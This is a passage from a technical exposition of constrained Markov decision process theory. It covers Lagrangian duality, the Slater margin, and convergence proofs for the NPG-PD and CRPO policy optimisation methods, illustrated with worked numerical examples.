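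V_r^⋆ is not known in advance, but two reward values can differ by at most 1/(1−γ). This gives the cruder bound 1/((1−γ)ξ), which is 2 in the example. Ding and colleagues cap the multiplier at twice this bound, or 4 in the example. The extra factor of two lets them use a lemma that derives the two inequalities needed for a guarantee from a single inequality.

### From a Lagrangian gap to a constraint error

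The proofs first bound a weighted sum of the optimality gap and the constraint error. A small sum does not by itself guarantee that both are small, because a reward far above V_r^⋆ makes the gap negative, which could cancel a large constraint error.

Ding and colleagues' lemma rules this out if the weight on the constraint error is large enough. Let C ≥ 2λ^⋆, and suppose that a policy π satisfies

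V_r^⋆ − V_r(π) + C [ b − V_g(π) ]₊ ≤ δ

Then its constraint error is at most 2δ/C.

To see why, write x for the constraint error. The policy meets the limit b − x, so its reward is at most v(−x). The tangent inequality with τ = −x then gives

V_r(π) ≤ v(−x) ≤ V_r^⋆ + λ^⋆ x

Violating the constraint by x can raise the reward by at most λ^⋆x, so the optimality gap is at least −λ^⋆x. By assumption, the gap plus Cx is at most δ, which gives (C − λ^⋆)x ≤ δ. Because C is at least 2λ^⋆, C − λ^⋆ is at least C/2, and therefore x ≤ 2δ/C. The optimality gap is at most δ because Cx is never negative.

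The published proof justifies the tangent step differently, using the claim that V_r(π) ≤ V_r^⋆. That claim is false for some infeasible policies, including "always A". The lemma is still correct, because V_r(π) ≤ v(−x) follows directly from the definition of v.

In the example, the policy that picks A with probability 0.6 has an optimality gap of −1 and a constraint error of 1. With C = 2, the sum is 1 and the lemma bounds the error by 1, its exact value. With C = 1, the sum is zero for every policy that violates the constraint, so it gives no information about the size of the violation.

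The lemma also applies to averages over several policies, because some single policy has the same average reward and utility. A proof can therefore obtain both parts of the guarantee by bounding the weighted sum averaged over T updates, as the analysis of the primal-dual natural policy gradient does.

### The right multiplier does not identify the right policy

At λ^⋆ = 1 in the example, both actions have the same combined reward r + λg = 1, so every policy has a Lagrangian of 5, including "always A", which misses the limit by 5. If λ is slightly below 1, "always A" is the only maximiser, and if slightly above, "always B" is. The optimal policy picks each action half the time, and no value of λ makes it the only maximiser.

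*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is common. In its monitoring task, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. An optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the time. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and both multipliers equal 1 at the optimum. Every place then gives the same reward in the Lagrangian, so every policy maximises it. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to spend half the time at the base. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay permanently in the corresponding region.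 Neither response satisfies both constraints.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal constrained policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ^⋆, but other policies may also maximise it. At least one maximiser is always deterministic, so if the constrained problem requires randomisation, the Lagrangian must have several maximisers at λ^⋆, and some of them do not solve the constrained problem. To be optimal, a maximiser must also be feasible and, if λ^⋆ is positive, meet the limit exactly.

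The same four researchers wrote in 2019 that, without a duality gap, the constrained and weighted problems are essentially equivalent. Their later paper shows that this holds for the optimal values but not for the policies. This matters for the 2019 paper's convergence theorem, which bounds only the dual value D(λ) after a number of multiplier updates. In the example, D(0.99) = 5.05 is only 0.05 above the optimum, yet the policy that attains it is "always A".

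### Small and unknown margins

In finite problems, the duality gap is zero whenever some policy is feasible, even without the Slater condition, because a linear programme with finitely many variables has no gap if it has an optimal solution. For long-run average rewards, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) likewise obtains duality from feasibility alone and uses the Slater condition to bound λ^⋆. Without that condition, the optimal multipliers can be unbounded. If the limit in the example is raised from 5 to 10, only "always B" is feasible, and D(λ) equals its reward of 0 for every λ ≥ 1. The gap is still zero, but every λ ≥ 1 is optimal.

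A small positive margin can require a very large multiplier. Suppose that A has reward 1 and utility 0.49, B has reward 0 and utility 0.5, and b = 4.95. The optimal policy still picks each action half the time and earns 5. "Always B" now exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ^⋆ is 5/0.05 = 100. If a designer wrongly assumed a margin of 1, Ding and colleagues' formula would cap the multiplier at 20. A is the better action at every multiplier up to 20, so the algorithm would learn to pick A almost always and end up about 0.05 short of the limit, however long it trained.

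Understating the margin ξ is safe, because a policy that exceeds the limit by ξ also exceeds it by any smaller amount. It usually weakens the bound, since the constant C₂ in Ding and colleagues' theorem contains 2/ξ. But C₂ also contains 4ξ, so it is smallest when ξ is about 0.71. In the original example, using 0.71 instead of the true margin of 5 lowers C₂ from 2,040 to about 566.

Ding and colleagues consider the Slater condition mild because designers usually know some policy that exceeds the limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), however, cautions that the largest achievable margin is hard to estimate in practice, although any positive lower bound is enough. One way to find a lower bound is to ignore the reward and maximise the utility, which is an unconstrained problem. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity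 Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) show how to estimate the largest margin to within a factor of two using a simulator. This takes on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)³ξ²) extra samples, up to logarithmic factors, so a small margin also takes more samples to estimate.

A small margin ξ makes the problem itself harder if the user tolerates no constraint violation, but not if the user tolerates a small one. Vaswani and colleagues study an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from a simulator and then solves the estimated problem. If the user accepts a constraint error of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, which does not depend on the margin and is the same order as for an unconstrained problem. If the user accepts no violation, the number rises to |S||A|/((1−γ)⁵ε²ξ²), so halving the margin quadruples it. A matching lower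 bound shows that no method using such a simulator can do substantially better. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same contrast for algorithms that learn by acting in the environment.

The number of multiplier updates can grow even faster. When the objective is long-run average reward and no constraint violation is permitted, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a number of updates proportional to 1/(ε²ξ⁴), so halving the margin ξ requires sixteen times as many updates.

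### Restricted policy classes

The zero-gap proof needs a policy for every mixture of occupancy measures, and a neural network may be unable to represent some of these policies. Paternain and colleagues measure this limitation with a number κ, chosen so that for every policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most κ in total. They show that when the dual function is defined over only the representable policies, its minimum falls short of V_r^⋆ by at most an amount proportional to κ.

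With rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, replacing a policy by its nearest member of the class changes each value by at most κ/(1−γ)². The designer can first tighten the limit by this amount, find the best policy for the tightened problem, and then replace it by the nearest member of the class, which still meets the original limit. The total loss of reward is at most

(1 + λ_κ) κ / (1−γ)²

where λ_κ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. This bounds both the shortfall of the dual minimum and the duality gap within the class. If κ/(1−γ)² exceeds the largest achievable margin, the tightened problem is infeasible and the bound is infinite, so a small margin also demands a more accurate policy class.

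Paternain and colleagues' theorem divides by 1−γ where it should divide by (1−γ)², so its bound is too small when value is a discounted total. Their lemma bounds the difference between occupancy measures by κ/(1−γ), and converting occupancy into value divides by 1−γ again. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step until it takes a bad action, then nothing afterwards. If every policy in the class takes the bad action at least 0.5% of the time, κ is 0.01 and the best value falls from 100 to about 67. With a constraint that every policy easily satisfies, the published formula allows a loss of only 1.

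In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the policy had a separate table entry for every state and an exact solver was used for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. Making the policy class coarser, by forcing groups of neighbouring states to share action probabilities, increased the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

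A larger network does not necessarily reduce κ. Paternain and colleagues point out that networks in this literature usually output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance. However large the network, a bell-shaped distribution over steering angles, for example, cannot split its probability evenly between a sharp left and a sharp right, because a curve wide enough to cover both also puts much of its probability on angles near straight ahead.

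## The primal-dual natural policy gradient and its 1/√T proof

Even the optimal multiplier λ^⋆ does not single out the optimal policy, so an algorithm cannot simply find λ^⋆ and then train a policy against it. Primal-dual methods update the multiplier while they train the policy, raising it when the utility falls short of the limit and lowering it when there is a surplus. Ding and colleagues introduced the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) in 2020 and describe their analysis as the first finite-time guarantee for a policy-based primal-dual method in discounted constrained problems.

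### One update of NPG-PD

Each update changes the policy parameters θ and the multiplier λ once, starting from the current pair (π_t, λ_t):

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α F_t^† ∇_θ L(π_t, λ_t)

λ_{t+1} = clip( λ_t + β ( b − V_g(π_t) ) )

Here α and β are the two step sizes, F_t^† is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, and "clip" moves a number to the nearest point between 0 and 2/((1−γ)ξ). With λ_t held fixed, the policy step is an ordinary natural policy gradient step for the combined reward r + λ_t g. For tabular softmax policies it becomes

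π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) exp( α ( Adv_r(s, a) + λ_t Adv_g(s, a) ) / (1−γ) ) / Z_t(s)

where both advantages belong to π_t and Z_t(s) again makes the probabilities sum to one.

The theorem for NPG-PD sets α = 2 log|A| and β = 2(1−γ)/√T. In the one-state example, each policy step multiplies the odds of A against B by 2^(20(1−λ_t)). From even odds and λ = 0, a single update raises the odds to about a million to one. The policy now picks A almost every time, and its utility is 5 below the limit, so the multiplier λ starts to rise. With T = 10,000 updates, β is 0.002, so λ grows by 0.01 per update and passes 1 after about 100 updates.

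From then on each update lowers the odds of A, but they have grown so large that it takes about another 100 updates to bring them back to even. By then λ is about 2, so the policy switches to B almost at once, and λ begins to fall. A full cycle takes roughly 400 updates, and the next one looks much the same. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots similar oscillations of NPG-PD on a constrained problem with one state and two actions. Nearly every policy in such a run is close to "always A" or "always B", and only the average over the run comes close to the optimum.

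### The two bounds

With these step sizes, Ding and colleagues prove that after T updates

(1/T) Σ_t ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_t) ) ≤ 7 / ( (1−γ)² √T )

[ b − (1/T) Σ_t V_g(π_t) ]₊ ≤ ( 2/ξ + 4ξ ) / ( (1−γ)² √T )

where the sums run from t = 0 to T − 1. The proof starts from the uniform policy and λ₀ = 0, although Ding and colleagues note that global convergence also holds from other starting points. The initial policy does not have to satisfy the constraint.

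The bounds also do not depend on the initial distribution ρ and need no coverage assumption, because the natural gradient cancels the state-visitation frequencies. The theorem does assume that the algorithm has the exact advantages in every state.

### One update improves the weighted value

The proof follows the unconstrained one until the multiplier gets in the way. Let W_t(π) = V_r(π) + λ_t V_g(π) be the value of the combined reward. Within one update λ_t is a constant, so the earlier improvement inequality applies to W_t. For every distribution μ of starting states,

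W_t(π_{t+1}) − W_t(π_t) ≥ ((1−γ)/α) E_{s∼μ} [ log Z_t(s) ] ≥ 0

where both values on the left start from μ.

An update can raise the weighted value while lowering either the reward or the utility. Suppose that in the one-state example the policy picks A with probability 0.6 and λ_t is 1.5. The next update divides the odds of A by 1,024. The reward drops from 6 to about 0.015 and the utility rises from 4 to about 9.985, so the weighted value rises from 12 to about 15. In the first update, where λ = 0, the reward doubles and the utility falls almost to zero.

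The constrained proof bounds only averages over the run. Because the reward can fall from one update to the next, a bound on the average no longer carries over to the final policy.

### Summing over updates

The performance difference lemma, applied to the combined reward with the optimal policy π^⋆ as the comparison, gives

W_t(π^⋆) − W_t(π_t) = (1/α) E_{s∼d^⋆} [ KL(π^⋆ ‖ π_t) − KL(π^⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ]

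Setting μ = d^⋆, the optimal policy's state-visitation distribution, in the improvement inequality bounds the average of log Z_t by the improvement in W_t. When summed over all updates, the divergences telescope to at most log|A|, and the reward part of the improvement telescopes to at most 1/(1−γ).

The utility part does not telescope, because each increase in utility carries the multiplier of its own update. Rearranging the sum separates the effect of the moving multiplier:

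Σ_t λ_t ( V_g(π_{t+1}) − V_g(π_t) ) = λ_T V_g(π_T) − λ₀ V_g(π₀) + Σ_t ( λ_t − λ_{t+1} ) V_g(π_{t+1})

The utility differs from the limit by at most 1/(1−γ), so one update moves λ by at most β/(1−γ). Starting from zero, λ_T can therefore be at most βT/(1−γ). Since V_g is at most 1/(1−γ), the first term and the last sum are each at most βT/(1−γ)². Putting the pieces together and dividing by T gives

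(1/T) Σ_t [ V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_t) + λ_t ( V_g(π^⋆) − V_g(π_t) ) ] ≤ log|A|/(αT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2β/(1−γ)³

If β is zero, the multiplier stays at zero and the right side is the 1/T bound for unconstrained NPG. The last term arises because the multiplier changes between iterations. The policy step size α appears only in the first term, which shrinks as α grows, so the theorem sets no upper limit on α. As α grows, the policy step approaches policy iteration for the current combined reward.

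### Bounding the optimality gap

The left side of this inequality is the optimality gap plus a second term, which can be negative. If the policies had large utility surpluses whenever λ was high, the surpluses could offset a large gap in reward. The multiplier update limits this offset because surpluses push λ back towards zero.

To make this precise, the proof follows the square of the multiplier. Clipping cannot increase the square, so

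λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2β λ_t ( b − V_g(π_t) ) + β² / (1−γ)²

Summing from λ₀ = 0 and using λ_T² ≥ 0 gives

(1/T) Σ_t λ_t ( V_g(π_t) − b ) ≤ β / ( 2(1−γ)² )

The optimal policy is feasible, so V_g(π^⋆) is at least b, and the surpluses weighted by λ_t can hide at most β/(2(1−γ)²) of the average gap. Adding this amount to the previous bound yields

average optimality gap ≤ log|A|/(αT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2β/(1−γ)³ + β/(2(1−γ)²)

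With the theorem's step sizes, the four terms are at most 0.5, 1, 4 and 1 times 1/((1−γ)²√T). These coefficients sum to 6.5, which is rounded up to 7 in the theorem.

### Bounding the constraint error

For the constraint, the proof compares the changing multiplier with a fixed number λ between 0 and the cap. Clipping never increases the distance to a point inside the interval, so the argument for the square also works for (λ_t − λ)²:

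(1/T) Σ_t ( λ_t − λ ) ( V_g(π_t) − b ) ≤ λ²/(2βT) + β/(2(1−γ)²)

The bound on weighted surpluses is the case λ = 0. When the proof adds this inequality to the one for the weighted values, the terms λ_t V_g(π_t) cancel. What remains of the moving multiplier is λ_t (V_g(π^⋆) − b), which is never negative and can be dropped. The result is

average gap + λ ( b − average V_g ) ≤ log|A|/(αT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2β/(1−γ)³ + β/(2(1−γ)²) + λ²/(2βT)

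If the average utility is below the limit, the proof sets λ equal to its cap, C = 2/((1−γ)ξ). The left side is then the weighted sum in the duality lemma, with a single policy in place of the average. By the lemma, the constraint error is at most the right side multiplied by 2/C = (1−γ)ξ.

The cap must be at least 2λ^⋆ because the lemma requires a weight at least that large and the comparison point must lie inside the interval.

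With the step sizes of the theorem, the terms of order 1/√T add up to

( 1/ξ + 4ξ(1−γ) + ξ(1−γ)² ) / ( (1−γ)² √T )

In most problems this is well below the published constant. The published version uses 2/ξ instead of 1/ξ and omits the factor 1−γ from 4ξ(1−γ). The omission matters a great deal when γ is close to 1.

### Where the square root comes from

Only the multiplier step size β is left to choose. In the one-state example, with ξ = 5, the proof bounds the constraint error by

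1,025 β + 4/(βT) + 52.5/T

A large β makes the first term large, because the multiplier changes the combined reward faster than the policy can adapt. A small β makes the second term large, because constraint violations add up during the many updates the multiplier needs to grow large enough to affect the policy.

However large T is, the bound never falls below 1.025 if β is fixed at 0.001, or below 4 if β is 1/T. The two terms shrink at the same rate only when β is proportional to 1/√T, and both then shrink as 1/√T. With the theorem's β = 0.2/√T, the terms are 205/√T and 20/√T. A step about a third as large would be best for this example, reducing the sum from 225/√T to about 128/√T, but the rate would still be 1/√T.

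The bound on the optimality gap has no term in 1/(βT), so with a very small β it would fall like 1/T. The method would then be close to unconstrained NPG, whose reward soon reaches or exceeds that of the best feasible policy. In this proof, the slower 1/√T rate comes entirely from having to meet the constraint as well. Ding and colleagues point out that their rate matches the one achievable in online convex minimisation with convex constraint sets, although their problem is not convex in the policy's parameters.

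### The bounds in numbers

The table shows how many updates each bound needs in the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 5, using both the published constants and the smaller ones from the proof. Neither the gap nor the constraint error can exceed 5 in this example.

| Bound | Value after T updates | Updates to fall to 5 | Updates to fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality gap, as published | 700/√T | 19,600 | 49 million |
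| Optimality gap, from the proof | 410/√T + 100.5/T | 6,800 | 17 million |
| Constraint error, as published | 2,040/√T | 166,000 | 416 million |
| Constraint error, from the proof | 225/√T + 52.5/T | 2,000 | 5.1 million |

The constraint seems to require over eight times as many updates as the reward under the published constants, but it requires fewer than the reward under the constants from the proof. The difference between the two published bounds therefore reflects how the proof was simplified more than how the algorithm behaves.

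These numbers of updates are sufficient, but a run may need fewer. The multiplier gives a tighter bound on the constraint error. Apart from clipping, λ is β times the accumulated shortfall, so if it never reaches its cap during a run, the constraint error of the average is at most λ_T/(βT), which can be calculated when the run ends. In the example, λ never rises much above 2, so the error is at most about 10/√T. After 10,000 updates this is 0.1, whereas the published bound is 20.4.

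At γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap is 70,000/√T. In the one-state example, b must rise to 50 to still require half of the maximum utility. The gap is then at most 50, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 1.96 million.

Ding and colleagues also ran a version of NPG-PD with estimated values on six simulated walking robots that had to stay below a speed limit. They compared it with four other methods, using three random seeds. On the ant and humanoid robots, NPG-PD earned higher rewards than all four at similar speeds. On a one-legged hopper, early oscillations slowed its learning, but it ended with higher rewards than two of the newer methods. The tabular theorem does not cover these experiments, but they show that the method can be useful long before a worst-case bound becomes informative.

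### Plain policy gradients

The natural gradient is what makes the 1/√T proof work. Ding and colleagues also analyse a simpler primal-dual method whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. It takes a plain gradient step on the Lagrangian, moves to the nearest valid policy, and updates the multiplier as NPG-PD does. Their bounds on the average gap and on the constraint error of the average both have the form

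constant × |S| |A| D² / ( (1−γ)⁶ T^(1/4) )

where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient, computed with the initial distribution ρ. The theorem requires ρ to be positive in every state, and the bounds grow with the numbers of states and actions. Because of the fourth root, a tenfold smaller error takes ten thousand times as many updates, compared with a hundred times for NPG-PD.

The constants are also far larger. In the one-state example, the leading term of the proof's bound on the gap is about 45 million divided by T^(1/4), which stays above 5 until T exceeds 10^27. The guarantee therefore has no practical use on such a small problem, though the bound is little evidence of how the method actually performs there.

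The proof works with occupancy measures. Let G_t be the weighted gap W_t(π^⋆) − W_t(π_t). Moving the occupancy measure a fraction ε of the way to the optimal one closes a fraction ε of this gap, because value is linear in occupancy. The action probabilities change as well, and the curvature of the value in these probabilities costs at most Kε² for some constant K. The gradient step does at least as well as the best such move. With the optimal ε this gives, for gaps that are not too large,

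G_{t+1} ≤ G_t − G_t²/(4K) + cβ

where cβ is the effect of the change in the multiplier. When G_t is small, its square is much smaller, so progress stalls once G_t²/(4K) has fallen to cβ. The gap then remains of order √β. For NPG-PD, the moving multiplier costs only an amount of order β. With β proportional to 1/√T, the plain method is therefore left with an error of order T^(−1/4).

The theorem also requires the initial policy to earn at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, a condition Ding and colleagues call restrictive. A feasible policy can meet it only if it is already optimal, so in practice training would have to start from a policy that violates the constraint, such as the solution of the unconstrained problem. The condition ensures that G₀ is not positive, since λ₀ is zero. Ding and colleagues left a less restrictive result to future work.

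Their recursion does not need the condition. If G₀ is large, the quadratic term reduces the gap to order T^(−1/4) within O(T^(1/4)) updates. These early updates add at most O(T^(−3/4)) to the average over the whole run, which is negligible next to the existing bound.

In 2022, Ying and colleagues published a theorem that does not need the condition and gives a better rate. Their method also combines a projected gradient step on the policy with a projected step on the multiplier. They bound the average weighted gap by three terms, of order 1/(εT), ε and β/ε, where ε is again the fraction of the way to the optimal occupancy measure. Only the first term depends on the quality of the initial policy.

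Ying and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/3) and β = T^(−2/3), which makes the first term of order T^(−2/3) and the other two of order T^(−1/3). The constraint again adds a term of order 1/(βT), which is also T^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many updates. This rate improves on T^(−1/4) because the multiplier changes more slowly. Ding and colleagues used the larger β = T^(−1/2), whereas β = T^(−2/3) balances the errors of order √β and 1/(βT).

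This theorem requires that the policy class can represent every policy and that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the parameters. When the parameters are the action probabilities, the second condition holds if every policy visits every state with at least some fixed minimum frequency, so a coverage assumption is still needed. Ying and colleagues also prove a rate of 1/√T, but only for objectives that are strongly concave in the occupancy measure, which excludes ordinary expected reward because it is linear in that measure.

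Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, object that the constraint bound of Ying and colleagues lets violations at some updates cancel against surpluses at others. They avoid averages by replacing the primal-dual update. One of their methods solves a sequence of easier problems, each with a slightly shifted constraint and a penalty for moving far from the current point. They show that each of these problems has a strictly feasible point even if the original problem has none, so the method does not need the Slater condition. For problems that become convex after an invertible change of variables, the method brings both errors of the final point below ε using on the order of 1/ε³ gradient and function evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This bound has the same power of ε as the theorem of Ying and colleagues,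 and it holds even when the functions are not smooth.

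## The CRPO method, which switches between reward and constraint

A primal-dual method reacts to a violated constraint only once the multiplier has grown. In the NPG-PD run of the one-state example, the policy took about 200 updates to return to even odds. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), developed by Xu and colleagues, avoids this delay by dropping the multiplier. It checks the constraint before every update and then improves either the reward or the utility, never a weighted sum of the two. Xu and colleagues adapted it from cooperative stochastic approximation, which Lan and Zhou developed for convex problems with a single constraint.

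### The switching rule

CRPO first estimates the values of the current policy π_t. It then compares the utility with the limit b minus a tolerance η > 0:

if V_g(π_t) ≥ b − η, take an NPG step on the reward

if V_g(π_t) < b − η, take an NPG step on the utility

Both steps have the multiplicative form from the unconstrained case, with Adv_r in the exponent for a reward step and Adv_g for a utility step. With several constraints, CRPO takes a reward step only if all of them are within the tolerance. Otherwise, it improves any one constraint that is outside the tolerance. After T updates, CRPO returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from N₀, the set of policies from which it took a reward step.

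One run of CRPO on the one-state example uses exact values, T = 10,000, α = 0.000235 and η = 0.589. It starts from even odds, and each reward step raises the odds of A by about 0.24%. After 101 reward steps the utility is just below 4.41, so the next step increases the utility and undoes the last reward step. The two kinds of step then alternate. N₀ ends up with about 5,050 policies, whose average reward is 5.58 and whose average utility is 4.42.

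This run doesn't swing widely like NPG-PD, but it settles at the loosened limit of 4.41 instead of the true limit of 5. CRPO keeps taking steps to increase reward for as long as the tolerance η allows, so when reward and utility conflict, the final constraint error is close to η.

### The theorem

For tabular softmax policies and any initial policy, Xu and colleagues prove that the returned policy π_out satisfies

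V_r^⋆ − E[ V_r(π_out) ] ≤ C √(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5 √T )

b − E[ V_g(π_out) ] ≤ C √(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5 √T )

where C depends on the initial policy but not on T. The theorem sets α proportional to 1/√T and η to the same order as the bounds.

The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness in CRPO's value estimates. CRPO computes these estimates by temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The expectation E is only over the draw from N₀, so it is an average over the policies in that set.

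Each of the T updates needs roughly T steps of temporal-difference learning. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ learning steps in total.

### Why the reward steps are good on average

The proof compares every update with the best feasible policy π^⋆. The gap between π^⋆ and π_t is measured in reward at a reward step and as V_g(π^⋆) − V_g(π_t) at a utility step. With exact values, the identity behind the unconstrained NPG bound applies to each step, so this gap equals the decrease in divergence from π^⋆ plus the remainder log Z_t, averaged over the states that π^⋆ visits and divided by α. Because π^⋆ stays fixed, the divergences telescope over the whole run, even when some updates improve reward and others improve utility.

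Without constraints, every update improved the same value, so the remainders log Z_t telescoped. Under CRPO they do not, because a utility step can undo the gain of a reward step, and the same improvement can then recur thousands of times, as in the example. Each remainder therefore has to be small by itself, which requires a small step size.

With exact values, Hoeffding's lemma does this quickly. The advantages in a state average zero under π_t and span a range of at most 1/(1−γ), so log Z_t is at most α²/(8(1−γ)⁴). If the initial policy is uniform, summing over all T updates gives

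Σ_{t∈N₀} ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_t) ) + Σ_{t∉N₀} ( V_g(π^⋆) − V_g(π_t) ) ≤ U

with U = log|A|/α + αT/(8(1−γ)⁴)

At every utility step, V_g(π_t) is below b − η, while the optimal policy has a utility of at least b. Each term of the second sum is therefore greater than η, and

Σ_{t∈N₀} ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_t) ) + η ( T − |N₀| ) ≤ U

Each utility step uses more than η of the allowance U, so many of them would use it up. Xu and colleagues set η to at least 2U/T. N₀ then cannot be empty, because T utility steps would use more than ηT, which is at least 2U. The proof has two cases. If the optimality gaps in N₀ sum to zero or less, the policies in N₀ are on average at least as good as π^⋆. If the sum is positive, the utility steps use less than U, which is at most ηT/2, so more than half of all updates are in N₀ and their average gap is at most 2U/T.

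Half that tolerance is enough. With η = U/T, the last inequality says that the gaps in N₀ sum to at most η|N₀|, so their average is at most η without any division into cases. The best step size is α = (1−γ)² √(8 log|A| / T), which gives

η = U/T = √( log|A| / 2 ) / ( (1−γ)² √T )

The run above used these settings. In the one-state example, the average gap and the constraint error are each at most 59/√T, so about 350,000 updates guarantee that both are at most 0.1. With the smaller constants from its proof, the NPG-PD bound required 17 million updates for the gap and 5.1 million for the constraint error.

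The published constants are larger, partly because they allow for estimation error. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues bound the gap in the one-state example by 778/√T. They bound the remainder using the distance the parameters move in one update, so the result depends on the numbers of states and actions.

In that part of the proof, the parameters change by α/(1−γ) times the estimated Q values, but one line omits the factor 1/(1−γ). The corrected remainder is proportional to α√(|S||A|)/(1−γ)⁴, whereas the lemma has α|S||A|/(1−γ)³. When the Q values are exact, Hoeffding's lemma still proves the published inequality if |S||A| is at least 1/(16(1−γ)), which for γ = 0.99 means at least seven state-action pairs. The appendix also makes η slightly too small for its own condition, because it uses a term c² where the proof needs 2c², with c being the largest reward or cost. Neither slip changes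 the 1/√T rate.

### Small steps in place of a multiplier

NPG-PD can take large policy steps because its multiplier changes slowly. CRPO has no multiplier, so its policy has to change slowly instead. Suppose CRPO used NPG-PD's step size, α = 2 log|A|, in the one-state example and started from a policy that picks A with probability 0.2. The first reward step multiplies the odds of A by about a million, which reduces the utility almost to zero. The next step divides the odds by the same factor and restores the initial policy. These two steps repeat forever, so every policy in N₀ earns 2, although 5 is achievable.

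The step size α therefore has to balance two errors. The term log|A|/(αT) is large when α is small, because the policy changes slowly, while the remainder α/(8(1−γ)⁴) grows with α, because each switch overshoots. Choosing α of order 1/√T makes both terms of order 1/√T. η must be at least their sum.

This argument requires only one feasible policy and does not use the Slater margin ξ, whereas NPG-PD needs a positive lower bound on ξ to cap its multiplier. Dropping the margin is consistent with Vaswani and colleagues' result that the margin does not affect the number of samples needed when the user tolerates a small violation.

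A small margin still matters when choosing η. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.05, "always A" falls short of the limit by only 0.05. If η is 0.05 or more, CRPO never takes a utility step and learns to pick A almost every time. Under the formula for η, keeping the error below 0.01 requires about 35 million updates.

### Which policies the two bounds describe

The theorem states both bounds as averages over N₀, but for the constraint the proof gives a stronger result, a bound that holds for each policy in N₀. A policy enters N₀ only if its estimated utility is at least b − η. Xu and colleagues choose the number of learning steps so that, with high probability, each estimate is within √((1−γ)|S||A|/T) of the true value. Every policy in N₀ therefore falls short of the limit by at most η plus this amount, so the guarantee does not rely on surpluses at some updates offsetting violations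 at others.

The reward bound has no such counterpart for individual policies. Suppose training in the one-state example starts from a policy that picks A once in a thousand steps. With T = 10,000, and with α and η adjusted to this start (0.00047 and 1.175), CRPO takes more than 1,200 reward steps before the policy earns 2.5. These policies are all feasible, so they belong to N₀. The average gap over N₀ is only about 0.15, because later policies use the tolerance to earn more than the best feasible policy. Yet a policy drawn at random from N₀ has about a 21% chance of earning less than half the achievable reward.

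Policies outside N₀ have no bound on their constraint error. If the same run starts from a policy that picks A with probability 0.999, the first policy falls short of the limit by almost 5, and CRPO needs about 1,370 utility steps to come within the tolerance. CRPO never returns these policies, but a robot that learns by acting would have to execute them. The last policy of a run can also lie outside N₀, so neither bound applies if it is kept instead of the random draw.

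### Two control tasks with a fixed tolerance

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks with two constraints each. In Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 per step, for at most 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five forbidden bands of the track, and the other counts the steps in which the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height over 500 steps. The costs penalise applying a particular torque while either link swings anticlockwise.

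The researchers compared CRPO with a primal-dual method and with unconstrained training, using 10 random seeds. All three used neural networks and trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is close to NPG with an adaptive step size. They tuned the multiplier step of the primal-dual method for each task and kept η at 0.5 for CRPO. CRPO met the limits sooner and then stayed almost exactly at them. The primal-dual method also met them in the end, but it enforced the constraints too strongly or too weakly along the way and earned less reward. Unconstrained training earned the most reward but violated the limits.

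These results are some evidence that switching avoids the delay of a multiplier on two small tasks. They cannot confirm the 1/√T rate for the constraint, because in the theorem the constraint error shrinks as a result of η shrinking as T grows. With a fixed η, the proof still gives a shrinking bound on the average gap, but the bound on the constraint error stays at η however long training lasts. Testing the rate would have required repeating the training for several values of T, with smaller η and α for each larger T.

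On Acrobot they also varied η from 0.5 to 10, found almost identical learning curves, and concluded that CRPO needs little tuning. This is surprising because the one-state run settles at b − η, which depends directly on η. The scale of the task may explain the difference. The total cost of an Acrobot episode can reach 500, so a tolerance of 10 is only 2% of that. On a task with a tighter limit, the choice of η could matter much more.

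Xu and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage over NPG-PD, because their constraint bound for neural networks shrinks as 1/√T, while the 2020 NPG-PD bound for general policy classes shrinks as 1/T^(1/4). For tabular softmax policies, *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) lists a rate of 1/√T for both methods, on both reward and constraint. The claimed advantage therefore applies only to function approximation, and it rests on comparing two upper bounds.

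### Later switching methods

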